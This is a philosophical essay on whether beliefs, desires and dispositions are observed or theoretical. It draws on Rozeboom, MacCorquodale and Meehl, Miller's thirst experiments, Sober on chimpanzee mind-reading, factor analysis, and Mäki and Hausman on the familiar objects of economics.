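An economist who studies the café's customers might start where the waiter finished, with what the man wants. Her evidence is that he wanted water more than juice on Monday, juice more than tea on Tuesday, and so on. She concludes that he has a stable preference ordering. Whether "stable preference ordering" is theoretical relative to "wants" depends on what she means by it. If she means only that, throughout the month, he wanted each drink on a certain list more than the ones below it, she has defined the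 phrase in terms of his wants, and it is no more theoretical than "tall". If she means that something about him keeps the ranking as it is, even for pairs of drinks he has never had to choose between, she has inferred something beyond the wants that are her evidence, much as the waiter inferred something beyond the arm he saw.

"Moves his arm" can also be inferred from a more basic description. An arm can go up because of a spasm, or because somebody else lifts it. A neurologist whose patient has involuntary jerks may take as evidence only that his arm went up, and then have to infer whether he moved it.

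Rozeboom thinks the distinction between observed and inferred is, strictly, relative to a particular person at a particular time, because people differ so much in what they accept without inference. If so, "Are desires observed or inferred?" has no single answer. A waiter might infer that a man wants water, while an economist might use the same claim as evidence for something else. Calling a desire theoretical in this sense doesn't cast doubt on it, since Rozeboom allows that virtually every word may be theoretical relative to something.

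### Whether the property explains anything

In Molière's *Le Malade imaginaire* (1673), examiners ask a would-be doctor why opium makes people sleep. He answers that it contains a dormitive virtue, and they are delighted. The joke is a problem for Rozeboom because the candidate seems to have followed the first three steps of Rozeboom's account.

Philosophers have disagreed widely about whether such answers explain anything. Ringen (1982), in *The Explanatory Import of Dispositions*, puts David Hume at one extreme, for holding that faculties and "occult qualities" explain nothing, and David Armstrong at the other, for concluding that dispositions are causes. Ringen reports that most philosophers held a position in between. They assumed that mentioning a disposition helps explain a thing's behaviour, but denied that disposition words stand for causes. Ringen notes that they had therefore put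 considerable effort into looking for another account of how the explanation works.

The psychologist Walter Weimer raised the objection against his own discipline in an exchange with Rozeboom published in 1984. He argued that an analysis in terms of dispositions is inadequate for a science that aims to explain, both on the classical logical empiricist view of explanation and on newer views that don't treat explanation as logical deduction. Rozeboom answered that dispositions do explain, and accused Weimer of preferring a show to an analysis. Weimer complained that Rozeboom was reading him as a diehard behaviourist would and had badly distorted his argument, which did not depend on any particular philosophy of science.

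The force of the objection depends on what disposition words mean. If "opium is soporific" only means that people who take opium fall asleep, it can't explain why they do. On Rozeboom's account, it also means that something about the opium causes the sleep, rather than the dark bedroom or the patients' faith in their doctor. It implies that the opium has this property even in the jar, so a chemist might be able to find it there, as Sertürner did. The candidate's answer was therefore informative, though only slightly. Weimer still has a point if an explanation should show how a result comes about, since calling opium soporific doesn't show how it causes sleep.

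"He took the chocolate because he prefers it" is a thin explanation of the same kind. It rules out that he grabbed the nearest tub or copied his sister, but it doesn't specify what happens in him when he chooses.

Owens argues that we do not, and cannot, ascribe dispositions by picking out particular internal properties with particular causal roles. He still thinks that ascribing a disposition, including a belief or desire, can provide a causal explanation. If he is right, the parent can give the cause of her son's choice without referring to any particular thing inside him, and Rozeboom's third step is mistaken about how we use the words.

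### Whether a disposition is the same thing as its base

Armstrong argued that there must be something there to refer to. Suppose a rubber band stretches by an inch whenever someone pulls it with a certain force. Nobody pulled it yesterday, but we are confident that it would have stretched by an inch if somebody had. Armstrong asked what entitles us to this confidence. We have an answer if some state of the band made it stretch on the other occasions and the band was still in that state yesterday. The question is harder to answer if the disposition consists only of actual and possible stretchings, because yesterday's possible stretching is what we wanted a reason to believe in.

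Armstrong then identified the disposition with that state. On this view, the band's elasticity is whatever feature of its molecules makes it stretch and spring back, much as lightning is an electrical discharge. Rozeboom comes close to agreeing. He thought it more promising to analyse dispositions in terms of bases than in terms of conditionals, and he criticised attempts to treat the disposition and the base as two separate things, though he called these attempts "not wholly misguided".

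Rozeboom's earlier work suggests how he understood dispositions. He insisted that two expressions can refer to the same thing without having the same meaning. A doctor in 1700 knew that opium was soporific but not that it contained morphine, so "soporific" and "contains morphine" differ in meaning. That doesn't imply that they refer to two properties, since the doctor knew about one property and lacked a description of it.

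This identification is hard to maintain when different things have the same disposition. Sugar and salt both dissolve in water, but sugar crystals consist of whole molecules and salt crystals of charged atoms. If solubility is the structure of sugar, then salt isn't soluble. Philosophers call this multiple realisability, the possibility that one disposition or mental state has different bases in different things. The bases could differ much more between minds. The boy and his sister may both prefer chocolate even though different neurons are responsible, and an octopus that prefers crab to shrimp has a nervous system very unlike theirs. Even the boy's own preference might have a different base at ten than at six.

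One reply is that solubility is a more abstract property, shared by sugar and salt, of having some structure that makes a thing dissolve in water. But in each case the particular structure seems to cause the dissolving by itself, which leaves nothing for the abstract property to cause. Lewis preferred to let the answer vary with the kind of thing, so that pain might be one state in human beings and another in Martians. We could likewise say that solubility is one property in sugar and another in salt.

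Rozeboom's 1970 argument suggests a different reply, although he did not present it as one. If a theoretical term refers to whatever meets the conditions set by its use, more than one thing may meet them. Rozeboom therefore concludes that theoretical terms do not, in general, have unique referents. "Soluble" could then refer to both the structure of sugar and the structure of salt, and we would not need to look for a further property underlying both.

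Rozeboom's account requires a change in logic. Suppose that two people broke into the house, one left-handed and the other bald. "Jack is left-handed" is true because of one burglar, and "Jack is bald" is true because of the other. But "Jack is left-handed and bald" is false, since neither burglar is both. In ordinary logic, two truths cannot combine into a falsehood. Rozeboom thought that philosophers would therefore have to rebuild much of logic and the theory of meaning. He did not want to do this, and invited critics to show him where he had gone wrong. The only alternative he saw was the positivist view that we can refer to nothing beyond what our observational words already allow.

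That seems a lot to accept for the sake of a theory of disposition words, when we could usually just ask which burglar, or which substance, someone has in mind. The example is still a useful warning about minds. Suppose one child's preference for chocolate depends on her memories of particular treats, while another's depends on how sweet things taste to him and would remain even if he lost all such memories. A psychologist who combined results from both children into one account of "the preference for chocolate" would not have described either child correctly.

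Neuroscientists have found the bases of some simple dispositions that animals acquire by learning. The sea slug *Aplysia* withdraws its gill when something touches it. After an electric shock to the tail, it withdraws the gill more vigorously, partly because its sensory neurons now release more of the chemical that excites its motor neurons. *Cognitive Abilities as Macroscopic Dispositional Properties* treats the result of such learning as a new disposition, and treats the states of folk psychology the same way.

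Extending the account from the slug to Joe is a large step, because the slug's disposition has roughly one stimulus condition and one manifestation, while Joe's belief that there is beer in his fridge could show itself in what he says, where he walks and what surprises him. In split-brain patients, what controls speech can be separate from what guides a hand. Ontological induction may entitle us to say that something about Joe is responsible for all these manifestations, but not that it is a single thing.

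Rozeboom's account can accommodate that, because the property that "believes" refers to could be very complicated. The account also runs the risk that Churchland is right and nothing in Joe meets the conditions. Accepting more complicated properties reduces that risk, but it also makes Rozeboom's view harder to distinguish from Schwitzgebel's, since Schwitzgebel never denied that something inside people explains what they do. They would still disagree about whether we are talking about that something when we say that Joe believes there is beer in the fridge.

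## When inferring a hidden state adds to the explanation

A medical candidate in a Molière play says that opium sends people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". If sleep is the only effect we know about, this just renames what we already knew, and we can't use it to predict anything else. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz thinks such an answer becomes informative when there are several effects to explain. If they regularly occur together, we can propose that they have a common cause. This proposal is worth testing because it could be false, since each effect might have its own cause.

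Opium also relieves pain, suppresses coughs, slows breathing and shrinks the pupils. Morphine and heroin do all of this too, whereas barbiturates send people to sleep but do little for pain. This suggests that opium's effects all start from one property. If they do, a treatment that interferes with that property should reverse them together. Naloxone blocks the receptors that morphine acts on, and when a doctor gives it to someone who has overdosed, the patient wakes up, breathes faster and feels pain again, and her pupils widen.

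Similarly, a parent who has seen her son take chocolate, ask for it and sulk when it ran out can propose that one thing in him causes all three, and she can check this with something like the naloxone test. If she is right, and he goes off chocolate after eating a whole tub and being sick, he should stop taking it, asking for it and sulking about it at the same time.

### Summaries and hypotheses

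In the 1940s, psychologists who studied learning used terms such as "drive" and "habit strength" to connect what an experimenter did to a rat with what the rat did next. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948), in *On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables*, complained that their colleagues used these terms in two ways without noticing.

Some terms only summarise measurements. For example, to say that a wire has a resistance of two ohms is to say that ten volts will drive five amps through it, and so on for other voltages. Anyone who accepts all the measurements has to accept the resistance. MacCorquodale and Meehl call such a term an intervening variable, and they think the only question about it is whether it is convenient.

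An electron is different, because physicists who talk about electrons suppose that something they have not observed exists. MacCorquodale and Meehl call this a hypothetical construct. To illustrate the logic, they suppose that a gas consists of tiny particles that bounce off the walls of its container. With some further assumptions, a physicist can deduce that pressure times volume stays constant at a fixed temperature. But she can't deduce the particles from that law, so the law could hold even if there were none. The particles have what the philosopher Hans Reichenbach called surplus meaning.

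A term that starts as shorthand for observed quantities can come to refer to a hidden state. The psychologist Clark Hull calculated a rat's habit strength from the number, size and delay of its rewards and the interval between the signal and the rat's response. MacCorquodale and Meehl point out that one could group the four parts of his equation in 15 equivalent ways and name each group. It would be silly to ask which grouping is the real one. But if Hull adds that habit strength is a change in the rat's nervous system, he could be wrong even if his equation fits every rat.

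MacCorquodale and Meehl thought Freudians had come to treat "libido" as a thing. The word might start as a harmless label for a person's sexual needs, but soon Freudians say that libido flows, gets dammed up and returns to earlier channels. MacCorquodale and Meehl accepted unobserved things in principle, and insisted that hypothetical constructs exist, if they do, in the same sense as Singapore. But they argued that a construct has to fit what neighbouring sciences have found, and the nervous system has no pipes for libido to flow through. They allowed that neurons might turn out to have properties that match the metaphor.

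B. F. Skinner avoided this risk by using only intervening variables. Since he made no claims about what went on inside the rat, no discovery about its brain could refute him.

MacCorquodale and Meehl follow Carnap in counting solubility as an intervening variable, whereas Rozeboom counts it as a property that we infer. They considered whether such words might refer to some internal state, but set the idea aside because "state" by itself specifies almost nothing. That seems reasonable when there is one stimulus condition and one manifestation, but less so when there are several manifestations. "The same state makes him ask for chocolate and sulk without it" could be false even if "he asks for it" and "he sulks without it" are both true. It therefore has surplus meaning, even though we haven't said what the state is like.

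### Nine links or six

The psychologist Neal Miller gave the standard example in 1959. An experimenter can make a rat drink by withholding water, feeding it dry food or injecting it with salt solution. She can then measure how much the rat drinks, how fast it presses a bar for water, or how much bitter quinine she has to add before it refuses the water. If each cause affects each measure separately, there are 3 × 3 = 9 links to discover, but if all three causes produce thirst, and thirst produces all three behaviours, there are only 3 + 3 = 6.

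With two causes and two effects, there are four links with or without thirst as an intermediate state. With ten of each, adding thirst reduces the number of links from 100 to 20.

The simpler diagram could be wrong, because rats might have the nine separate links and no single state of thirst. But the two diagrams imply different things about how rats will behave. Suppose that twelve hours without water and a certain dose of salt each make rats drink 10 millilitres. If both treatments work only through thirst, and thirstier rats always drink more, the two groups must be equally thirsty. They should therefore press the bar at the same rate and refuse the water at the same concentration of quinine. The nine-link diagram gives no reason to expect this. If the deprived rats press twice as fast, some link bypasses thirst, or "thirst" is more than one state.

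Thirst "screens off" its causes from its effects, meaning that once we know how thirsty a rat is, knowing how it got that way doesn't help us predict what it will do. MacCorquodale and Meehl had noticed a similar requirement in physics. We can measure an electric current by the silver it deposits or by how far it deflects a needle, and it is an empirical discovery that the two methods agree.

Different measures of hunger sometimes give conflicting results. In 1950, Miller and two colleagues reported that rats with damage to part of the hypothalamus ate more than normal rats when food was freely available, but worked less hard to get food and were more easily put off by quinine. Their hunger had gone up if we judge it by how much they ate, but down if we judge it by how hard they worked. A single quantity can't go both up and down, so anyone who wants to keep the word "hunger" has to decide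 which of these behaviours it explains.

Differences between individual rats provide another test. In *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, the philosopher of science Elliott Sober (2018) explains that data on two responses to a stimulus may show whether a state lies between the stimulus and the responses, which data on only one response can't do. Suppose an experimenter deprives 100 rats of water for twelve hours, and 50 of them become thirsty. Of the thirsty rats, 80 per cent press the bar and 80 per cent accept bitter water. Of the others, 20 per cent do each. Overall, half the rats press the bar and half accept bitter water. If deprivation affected the two responses by separate routes, we would expect about 25 rats to do both. If both responses depend on thirst, and on nothing else that the rats differ in, we would expect 34 (32 thirsty rats and two others).

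A result of 34 would not prove that the shared state was thirst, since some rats might be livelier than others. In *Black box inference* (1998), Sober had proposed a general procedure for testing models with a middle state and applied it to conditioning and to the question of whether chimpanzees attribute mental states.

### Chimpanzees that may attribute mental states

In Miller's example, a scientist infers a state in a rat. The primatologist Andrew Whiten used the thirst diagram to ask when we should think that one animal infers a state in another. A chimpanzee might have many separate rules, such as one for rivals who are facing the food and another for rivals who are behind a wall. Or it might infer one thing from all these cues, whether the rival has seen the food, and use that to decide what to do in many situations.

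Brian Hare and colleagues had a low-ranking chimpanzee compete for food with a dominant one. When an opaque barrier hid one piece of food from the dominant, the subordinate tended to go for that piece. It showed no such preference when the barrier was transparent. The experimenters also hid food while the dominant either watched or was absent. In one version, they replaced the dominant who had watched with another who hadn't. Subordinates were more likely to take the food if their current rival had not seen it being hidden.

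Sober's *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds* compares two models of these results. In one, the subordinate has separate beliefs about opaque barriers, transparent barriers and who was present when the food went down. For each of these three beliefs, we have to estimate from the data how likely the subordinate is to take the food when it has the belief and when it lacks it, which makes six probabilities. In the other model, all that matters is whether the subordinate believes the dominant saw the food, so there are only two probabilities to estimate.

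The model with six probabilities should fit the data better, but some of the extra fit may come from matching accidents that won't happen again. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike proved that, under fairly general assumptions, we can estimate how well a model will predict new data from

> log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − *k*

where *k* is the number of quantities we had to estimate. The six-probability model has four more of these, so it gets the better score only if it raises the logarithm by more than 4, which means making the data about 55 times as probable. Fewer quantities are an advantage here because they tend to improve prediction, and taste does not come into it.

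However, the score estimates predictive accuracy, and Sober stresses that a model we know to be false can score better than one we know to be true. Even if the two-probability model scored better, a realist would still need a further argument that the subordinate has beliefs about what the dominant saw. Sober also has to assume that the physical set-up and the chimpanzee's other mental states completely determine what it believes, because he sees no other way to estimate the probabilities. On that assumption, chimpanzees with the same other mental states would all have the same belief in a given set-up, so there would be no differences in belief for the test with two responses to detect.

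Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, deny that attributing a theory of mind to chimpanzees makes explanations of their behaviour any more powerful or economical. A chimpanzee can only work out what a rival has seen from cues such as the rival's posture and any barriers. If it already has rules linking these cues to what the rival will do, it doesn't seem to need the extra step of thinking "she saw it". In *Snipping or Editing?*, the philosopher Kristin Andrews recounts how both sides appeal to simplicity, one by seeking a single explanation for many kinds of behaviour and the other by leaving out a variable. Sober warns that leaving a state out of an explanation is a reason to stay silent about whether it exists, but not yet a reason to deny it.

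According to The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Hayley Clatterbuck* (2015), Clatterbuck argues that Sober fails to answer this objection. She would apply the statistics to chimpanzees' own models of behaviour instead of the scientists' models. An advantage seems more likely there, because a chimpanzee with six rules has to learn each one separately from limited experience. One that pools its cues can apply what it learnt about walls to a rival who turns her back, and may predict her behaviour better.

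Even if a chimpanzee does pool its cues, it might not be inferring a mental state. In The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly*, the philosopher Tad Zawidzki suggested that an animal could sort behaviour by its goal, or by whether there was a clear line of sight to the food, without any idea of a mind. Stephen Butterfill agreed that he and Ian Apperly had been wrong to treat an intervening variable as sufficient for a theory of mind, since something like having eaten could also come between two pieces of behaviour.

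The same goes for Miller's rats. Their thirst might turn out to be just the saltiness of their blood. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, would count this against describing their thirst in terms of beliefs and desires. He thinks we should use such terms for a system only when they unify facts that no single mechanism unifies, and that the more mechanisms there are, the stronger the case for using them. His condition is almost the reverse of Schurz's. Schurz looks for a single cause behind many effects, whereas Bennett thinks that if we find a simple enough one, we should talk about that cause instead of beliefs and desires. The two conditions are compatible if a desire can be one cause at the level of the whole animal and many different mechanisms at a more detailed level.

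Bennett notes in *How to read minds in behavior* (1991) that Chisholm's and Geach's point about belief and desire also applies to animals. A thirsty rat will not press the bar unless it believes that the bar delivers water, so Miller's measures are comparable only when the rats have learnt how to get a drink.

### Four tests and one factor

Psychologists often can't manipulate the causes of the behaviour they study, and have only people's scores on various tests. Factor analysis, which goes back to Charles Spearman's work on intelligence in 1904, is a way of looking for hidden causes in such data. Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, connects it to Reichenbach's principle that when things are correlated, some shared causal structure should account for the correlation.

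Suppose many people take four tests, A, B, C and D, and we rescale every score to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. We suppose that each score depends on one hidden ability *f* and on something peculiar to that test:

> A = 0.9*f* + *a*  
> B = 0.8*f* + *b*  
> C = 0.7*f* + *c*  
> D = 0.6*f* + *d*

The numbers 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 are the loadings, which measure how closely each test follows the ability. If the leftover parts *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are unrelated to the ability and to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests A and B correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the others follow in the same way:

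| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.72 | | |
| C | 0.63 | 0.56 | |
| D | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

We can check the model without knowing the loadings. There are three ways to split four tests into two pairs, and for each we can multiply the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other:

- A with B, and C with D: 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024
- A with C, and B with D: 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.3024
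- A with D, and B with C: 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024

They are equal because each is the product of all four loadings. If A and B had correlated at 0.60 instead, the first product would have been 0.252, and in a large sample we would have to reject the idea that one ability accounts for all the correlations. As in Miller's example, the hidden state adds to the explanation only when there is enough data. With only three tests, there are three correlations and three loadings, so we can nearly always find loadings that fit.

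### Other causes of the same correlations

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the three products can agree even if there is no single ability. The agreement might instead come from thousands of small causes, none of which affects all the tests more than any other does.

The correlations in the table could also come from 10,000 tiny, unrelated skills, with each test drawing on a random selection of them. If test A uses 8,100 skills and test B uses 6,400, they will by chance share about 81 per cent of B's skills, or 5,184. If all the skills matter equally, the correlation is the number shared divided by the square root of 8,100 × 6,400, which is 5,184 / 7,200 = 0.72. If C uses 4,900 skills and D uses 3,600, the other five correlations also match the table, and so do the three products. Yet there is no single ability in this model, and people who score high on *f* just happen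 to have more of the 10,000 skills.

The tested abilities might also affect one another. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that a child's abilities start out unrelated and then strengthen one another. For example, a larger vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading enlarges the vocabulary. In a simplified version with four skills, each skill ends up at its own natural level plus a tenth of the final level of each of the other three. Even if the natural levels are unrelated and equally variable, every pair of skills will correlate at about 0.27. All three products will be equal, and a model with one factor will fit perfectly.

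The boy's behavior around chocolate could be like this. Perhaps he once asked for it on a whim, and his family began to expect him to ask. He may now take it partly because they hand it to him, and sulk when he doesn't get it because he has come to rely on it. His asking, taking and sulking would then occur together even though no single state caused all three from the start.

We can't tell from correlations alone which of these models is right, but we might be able to tell from interventions. Coaching someone in one of Thomson's tiny skills should slightly improve her scores on the tests that use it and not change her other scores. In the model where skills help one another, raising one skill's natural level should raise each of the other skills by an eighth as much. If there is a single ability, changing it should change all four scores in proportion to their loadings. But an injury that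 damaged all of Thomson's tiny skills equally would change the scores in the same proportions, so an intervention has to be fairly precise to distinguish the models.

Johnson's main concern would remain even if there were only one ability, because the four scores don't determine how much of it each person has. With our loadings, the best estimate of *f* from the scores has a variance of 0.88, but *f* itself must have a variance of 1. Johnson shows that we can get a possible *f* by adding any variable with a variance of 0.12 that is unrelated to the scores. Infinitely many candidates for the ability therefore fit the data equally well. The ability might be spread symmetrically around the average in one candidate, while in another a few people might have an exceptional amount of it.

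How much the candidates disagree depends on the tests. If we make one candidate by adding the extra part to our estimate and another by subtracting it, the two correlate at 0.88 − 0.12, or about 0.77. In Johnson's example, where the loadings are 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the correlation is only 0.48, so a person could be well above average on one candidate and below average on the other. More tests would reduce the disagreement. With forty tests, ten at each of our four loadings, the variance of the estimate would rise from 0.88 to about 0.99. But that assumes the new tests measure the same ability, which is part of what we wanted to know.

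One could avoid the problem by using the estimate itself and dropping *f*. But Johnson proves that no weighted total of the four scores can be the common factor, so this would be a different theory. In MacCorquodale and Meehl's terms, the total is an intervening variable and the factor is a hypothetical construct. The total summarises how people did on the tests, whereas reporting a factor means making a claim about why their results go together and accepting some uncertainty.

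The psychologist Brian Haig thinks that factor analysts should make that claim and mean it. He regards factor analysis as a way to form theories by reasoning from correlations to a real common cause that would explain them. At first, the researcher can say that there is such a cause but very little about its nature, much as in Rozeboom's ontological induction, so she then has to develop the idea and test it by other methods. This is a good defence against the charge that factors are dormitive virtues, since a common cause of four test results could fail to exist. But Thomson's 10,000 skills also explain the correlations, as do abilities that help one another, so a researcher who claims there is one cause needs another kind of evidence, such as a treatment that changes all the results together.

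## Beliefs and desires as ordinary things rather than theoretical posits

A psychologist who attributes four test scores to one underlying ability is proposing something that people didn't already believe in, whereas an economist who says that a customer bought tea because she wanted some doesn't seem to be proposing anything. Yet the economist Fritz Machlup thought that economics, like physics, relies on things nobody can observe. In 1960 he compared "money illusion", such as feeling richer after a 3 per cent pay rise when prices have gone up by 5 per cent, to the neutrino, a particle that physicists had inferred a quarter of a century before anyone detected one. He argued that nobody can directly experience an illusion in somebody else's mind, so economists can test claims about it only through their consequences.

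Hausman finds the comparison between firms and neutrinos misleading. Machlup wanted to shield assumptions such as "all firms try to maximise profits" from direct testing, but the trouble with such assumptions seems to be that they are false. We could hardly know that if our knowledge of firms depended on economics as much as our knowledge of neutrinos depends on physics.

### Things we can identify without a science

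Mäki says in *Realistic realism about unrealistic models* that economics describes firms, households, wages, prices, contracts and expectations, most of which people were dealing with long before there were economists. He calls such things commonsensibles and contrasts them with the quarks, photons and black holes of physics, which play no part in anyone's ordinary experience. According to Lehtinen, in *Uskali Mäki's realist philosophy of economics*, Mäki introduced the word in 1998 but had already described the idea in 1989, when he wrote of objects that we can reach through everyday experience and "commonsense frameworks".

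Commonsensibles differ from electrons in that we know them through everyday experience. Anyone can find out whether the corner shop is still in business by trying the door, whereas a physicist looking for an electron needs apparatus and a theory of how electrons affect it.

Unlike sense data, commonsensibles depend on frameworks. A visitor from a society without money could see the "£2" tag next to a loaf, and watch customers hand over metal discs, without realising that the loaf has a price. To recognise the price, she would need concepts such as owning and buying. Other people would have to share these concepts too, because a number is not the price if only one person treats it that way.

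Something can be "commonsensible" without being visible. Inflation is on Mäki's list, though nobody has ever seen it, and two people can make a contract over the phone without leaving anything to look at. Beliefs and preferences are on the list because ordinary adults can often tell, without training in psychology, that someone wants a drink or thinks the bus has gone. Mäki does call these states "observables of sorts", but his reason, as Lehtinen explains it, is that they are part of the human world as common sense understands it, not that an eye or an ear can detect them.

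Mäki also argues that we know about commonsensibles independently of economics. Friedman defended economic theories while admitting that their assumptions were often unrealistic. To judge that a theory describes firms wrongly, he must have had information about firms from outside the theory. By contrast, a physicist who suspected that the standard theory was wrong about electrons could check only by using more physics.

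### The argument from what a parent knows

Hausman's argument is about the people he calls anti-realists, who trust everyday claims but doubt that we can have evidence about the unobservable things that sciences postulate. We can set it out like this:

1. Economics explains choices by beliefs and preferences, and for the most part it adds no new kind of unobservable thing.
2. Beliefs and preferences have been part of the everyday understanding of the world for thousands of years.
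3. Part of that understanding is that people can know such things as that a son prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla.
4. So anyone who doubts that we can know about beliefs and preferences must also doubt that a mother can know this about her son.

An anti-realist about electrons can still agree with everyone else about everyday things like tables and ice cream. But preferences are also everyday things, so an anti-realist about preferences has to depart from what everyone else agrees on. Hausman concludes that any dispute economics raises about unobservables is also a dispute about everyday life.

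He concedes that beliefs and preferences are, strictly speaking, unobservable, and that the long history of talk about them is a dubious reason for believing in them. The second premise only places them on the everyday side of the anti-realist's line between ordinary things and theoretical posits.

Van Fraassen holds that someone who accepts a theory need believe only that it is right about what we can observe. A follower of his might say that the mother knows her son will take the chocolate and that everything else he does will fit, but suspends judgement about whether he has a preference at all. That position is consistent, but it isn't the everyday one. A mother who says she knows what her son prefers is not suspending judgement about it, and van Fraassen's follower would have to tell her that she is claiming too much.

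In *Microeconomic Laws* (1976), the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg treated beliefs and preferences as observable. Hausman thinks Rosenberg's basic insight was sound, but makes only the weaker claim that beliefs and preferences are no more problematic than observable things. On Rozeboom's account, which description fits could depend on the observer, since a mother might simply recognise a preference that a new babysitter would have to infer.

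### Getting the causes right

Mäki and Hausman agree that economics deals mostly with familiar things, but they disagree about what this means for scientific realism. Hausman thinks economists can largely ignore the debate, because it is about newly postulated entities and economics has few important ones, though he allows some exceptions, such as Marx's labour values. He also sees little point in a "realist" programme for economics when nearly everyone who writes about its methods is already a realist.

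Mäki thinks realists still have work to do, because we can know that people have beliefs and desires without knowing which causes produce an economic outcome. According to *Aspects of realism about economics* (1998), truth is a bigger problem than existence for a realist about economics.

George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market shows what Mäki has in mind. Suppose half the used cars in a town are good and worth £2,000 to a buyer, and half are bad and worth £1,000. Owners know which kind they have, but buyers can't tell, so they will pay at most the average, £1,500. The owners of good cars won't sell for less than £1,800, so they drop out. Buyers realise that only bad cars are left and now offer at most £1,000. The good cars stay unsold, even though buyers value them at £200 more than their owners do.

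The ingredients of this story are what owners know, what buyers believe and what both of them want. In Mäki's terms, the model modifies these commonsensibles and rearranges them into a causal picture that is not itself part of common sense. For instance, it assumes that every owner is a perfect judge of cars. Someone can be sure that buyers have beliefs and still doubt that the model's causal picture explains why good used cars are hard to find.

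John Elliot Cairnes in the nineteenth century and Lionel Robbins in the twentieth thought economists were better placed than physicists because they had more or less direct access to the basic causes of what they studied. Mäki agrees that everyday experience may put us in touch with the part of the world where the causes are, but he thinks it can't tell us which of the things there are the basic causes. Similarly, a parent may know that her son prefers chocolate without knowing whether he took it today because of that preference or out of habit.

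By 1992 Rosenberg was arguing that economics fails as a science because it relies on folk psychology. As Mäki reports his view, a science has to get better at prediction, and economics doesn't because beliefs and desires miss the deeper causes of behaviour. Evidently, something can be familiar and even observable but still be a poor basis for a science. Mäki replies that economists can improve their predictions by further modifying and rearranging the familiar things. Earlier models assumed that buyers and sellers knew the same facts, so they gave no reason to expect warranties on used cars. In Akerlof's town, an owner could persuade buyers that her car was good by offering a warranty that would cost the owner of a bad car too much.

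Hausman agrees that economists need to know about causes, so part of his disagreement with Mäki is over whether "realism" is a helpful name for the subject. But Lehtinen points out that neither of them can use commonsensibles, such as sellers and buyers, to show that a theory is right about what causes what, even though we know about these things independently of the theory. If van Fraassen doubts whether theories are true, as well as whether the things they mention exist, the familiarity of those things doesn't remove his doubts.

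### Witches and tables

For centuries most people in Europe took it for granted that there were witches, and courts executed tens of thousands of people for witchcraft. We can put witches into an argument of the same form as Hausman's:

1. A witch-finder's manual adds no new kind of being.
2. Witches have long been part of everyday understanding.
3. Part of that understanding is that villagers can know that one of their neighbours is a witch.
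4. So anyone who doubts that we can know about witches must also doubt that the villagers know this about their neighbour.

The conclusion is true, and the right response was to doubt that the villagers knew. An argument of this form shows that we must accept or reject two beliefs together, but it doesn't show that we should accept them. Hausman himself sets aside philosophers who deny that beliefs and preferences exist, and he accepts that in a debate with them we can't treat claims about beliefs as observations.

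The mother has better evidence than the villagers. If she is wrong about the chocolate, she will probably find out the next time she buys ice cream, or her son will tell her. The villagers could blame any cow's death on a curse, and if a sick cow recovered, they could say that the curse had been weak or that someone had lifted it. A long history counts in favour of a belief only if people would have noticed its failures. Belief in preferences passes that test much better than belief in witches, but the support comes from its successes, and its age matters only because it has given people time to notice failures.

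The villagers were right that the neighbour, the quarrel and the dead cow existed, but wrong that she had the power to do harm by magic. Mäki wants to treat the existence of a commonsensible as settled and leave its causal role open. We can't do that with witches, because having such a power is what makes someone a witch. If helping to cause choices is part of what makes something a preference, we can't do it with preferences either.

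Science has also changed our beliefs about familiar things without persuading everyone that they don't exist. McAllister (2023), in *Common sense and the difference between natural and human sciences*, retells an example from the physicist Arthur Eddington's 1927 lectures. Eddington said he was writing at two tables, one coloured and substantial, the other mostly empty space with electric charges rushing about. He claimed physics had shown that only the second was really there. The philosopher Susan Stebbing replied that the everyday table is solid, because part of what "solid" means is being solid in the way tables are. If she was right, physicists had discovered what a solid table is like inside.

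We could defend preferences the way Stebbing defends solidity. We learn the word "prefers" from cases like a boy who asks for chocolate, takes it and sulks when it runs out, so on this defence he prefers chocolate. But learning a word from standard examples doesn't guarantee that it is true of them, since villagers learnt "witch" this way and their neighbour was not a witch. Stebbing's defence works for "solid" because people could use the word without any view about what tables are like inside. Whether it works for "prefers" depends on how much we claim about causes when we use the word.

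McAllister offers another reason to think that beliefs and desires will fare better than much else in the common-sense picture. In 1933 the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead observed that natural science had gradually discarded every feature of that picture, but that it still prevailed in the humanities. McAllister explains this difference with an idea from the nineteenth-century German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey. Natural scientists can pick out their phenomena from data alone, but anyone who studies the mind needs common-sense understanding to pick out mental phenomena at all. For example, a neuroscientist looking for the brain activity that goes with wanting a drink must already have some way of telling which volunteers want one.

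If that is right, researchers can't drop the idea of wanting the way chemists dropped phlogiston. But needing the idea to start an investigation doesn't guarantee that the results will support it. The neuroscientist may use common sense to sort her volunteers and then find that those who want a drink share no single state.

### Whether an old inference is still an inference

Few people had heard of germs before the nineteenth century, but today many three-year-olds wash their hands because of them. Although germs are now part of everyday understanding, the evidence for them still comes from microscopes and laboratory cultures. That evidence would be no stronger if children had been hearing about germs for two thousand years.

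Perhaps preferences have a similar history, and somebody long ago first posited them to explain what other people did. An economist who mentions them today adds nothing new, which is all that Hausman's first premise requires. But we still have to work out what a stranger wants from what he says and does. So the argument shows that economists make no new kind of inference when they explain a purchase by what the buyer wanted, but not that nobody makes an inference. Hausman would probably agree, since he thinks that even seeing a table involves an implicit inference.

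Mäki's category depends on how we identify something, not on how long we have known about it. Germs presumably fail his test, however familiar they are, because someone has to use a microscope to find them. Preferences pass it, but they could still be inferred, because people make inferences all the time without help from science. For example, a gardener who finds her dahlias blackened one October morning can conclude, without any theory of plant cells, that there was a frost in the night. She is still inferring the frost, because she was asleep when it came.

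Rozeboom and Hausman therefore disagree less than they seem to. Rozeboom's view that dispositional concepts belong to a primitive science is about how claims using those concepts are supported, while Hausman's view that beliefs and preferences belong to common sense is about who already accepts them. Both can be right if part of our common sense began as primitive science.

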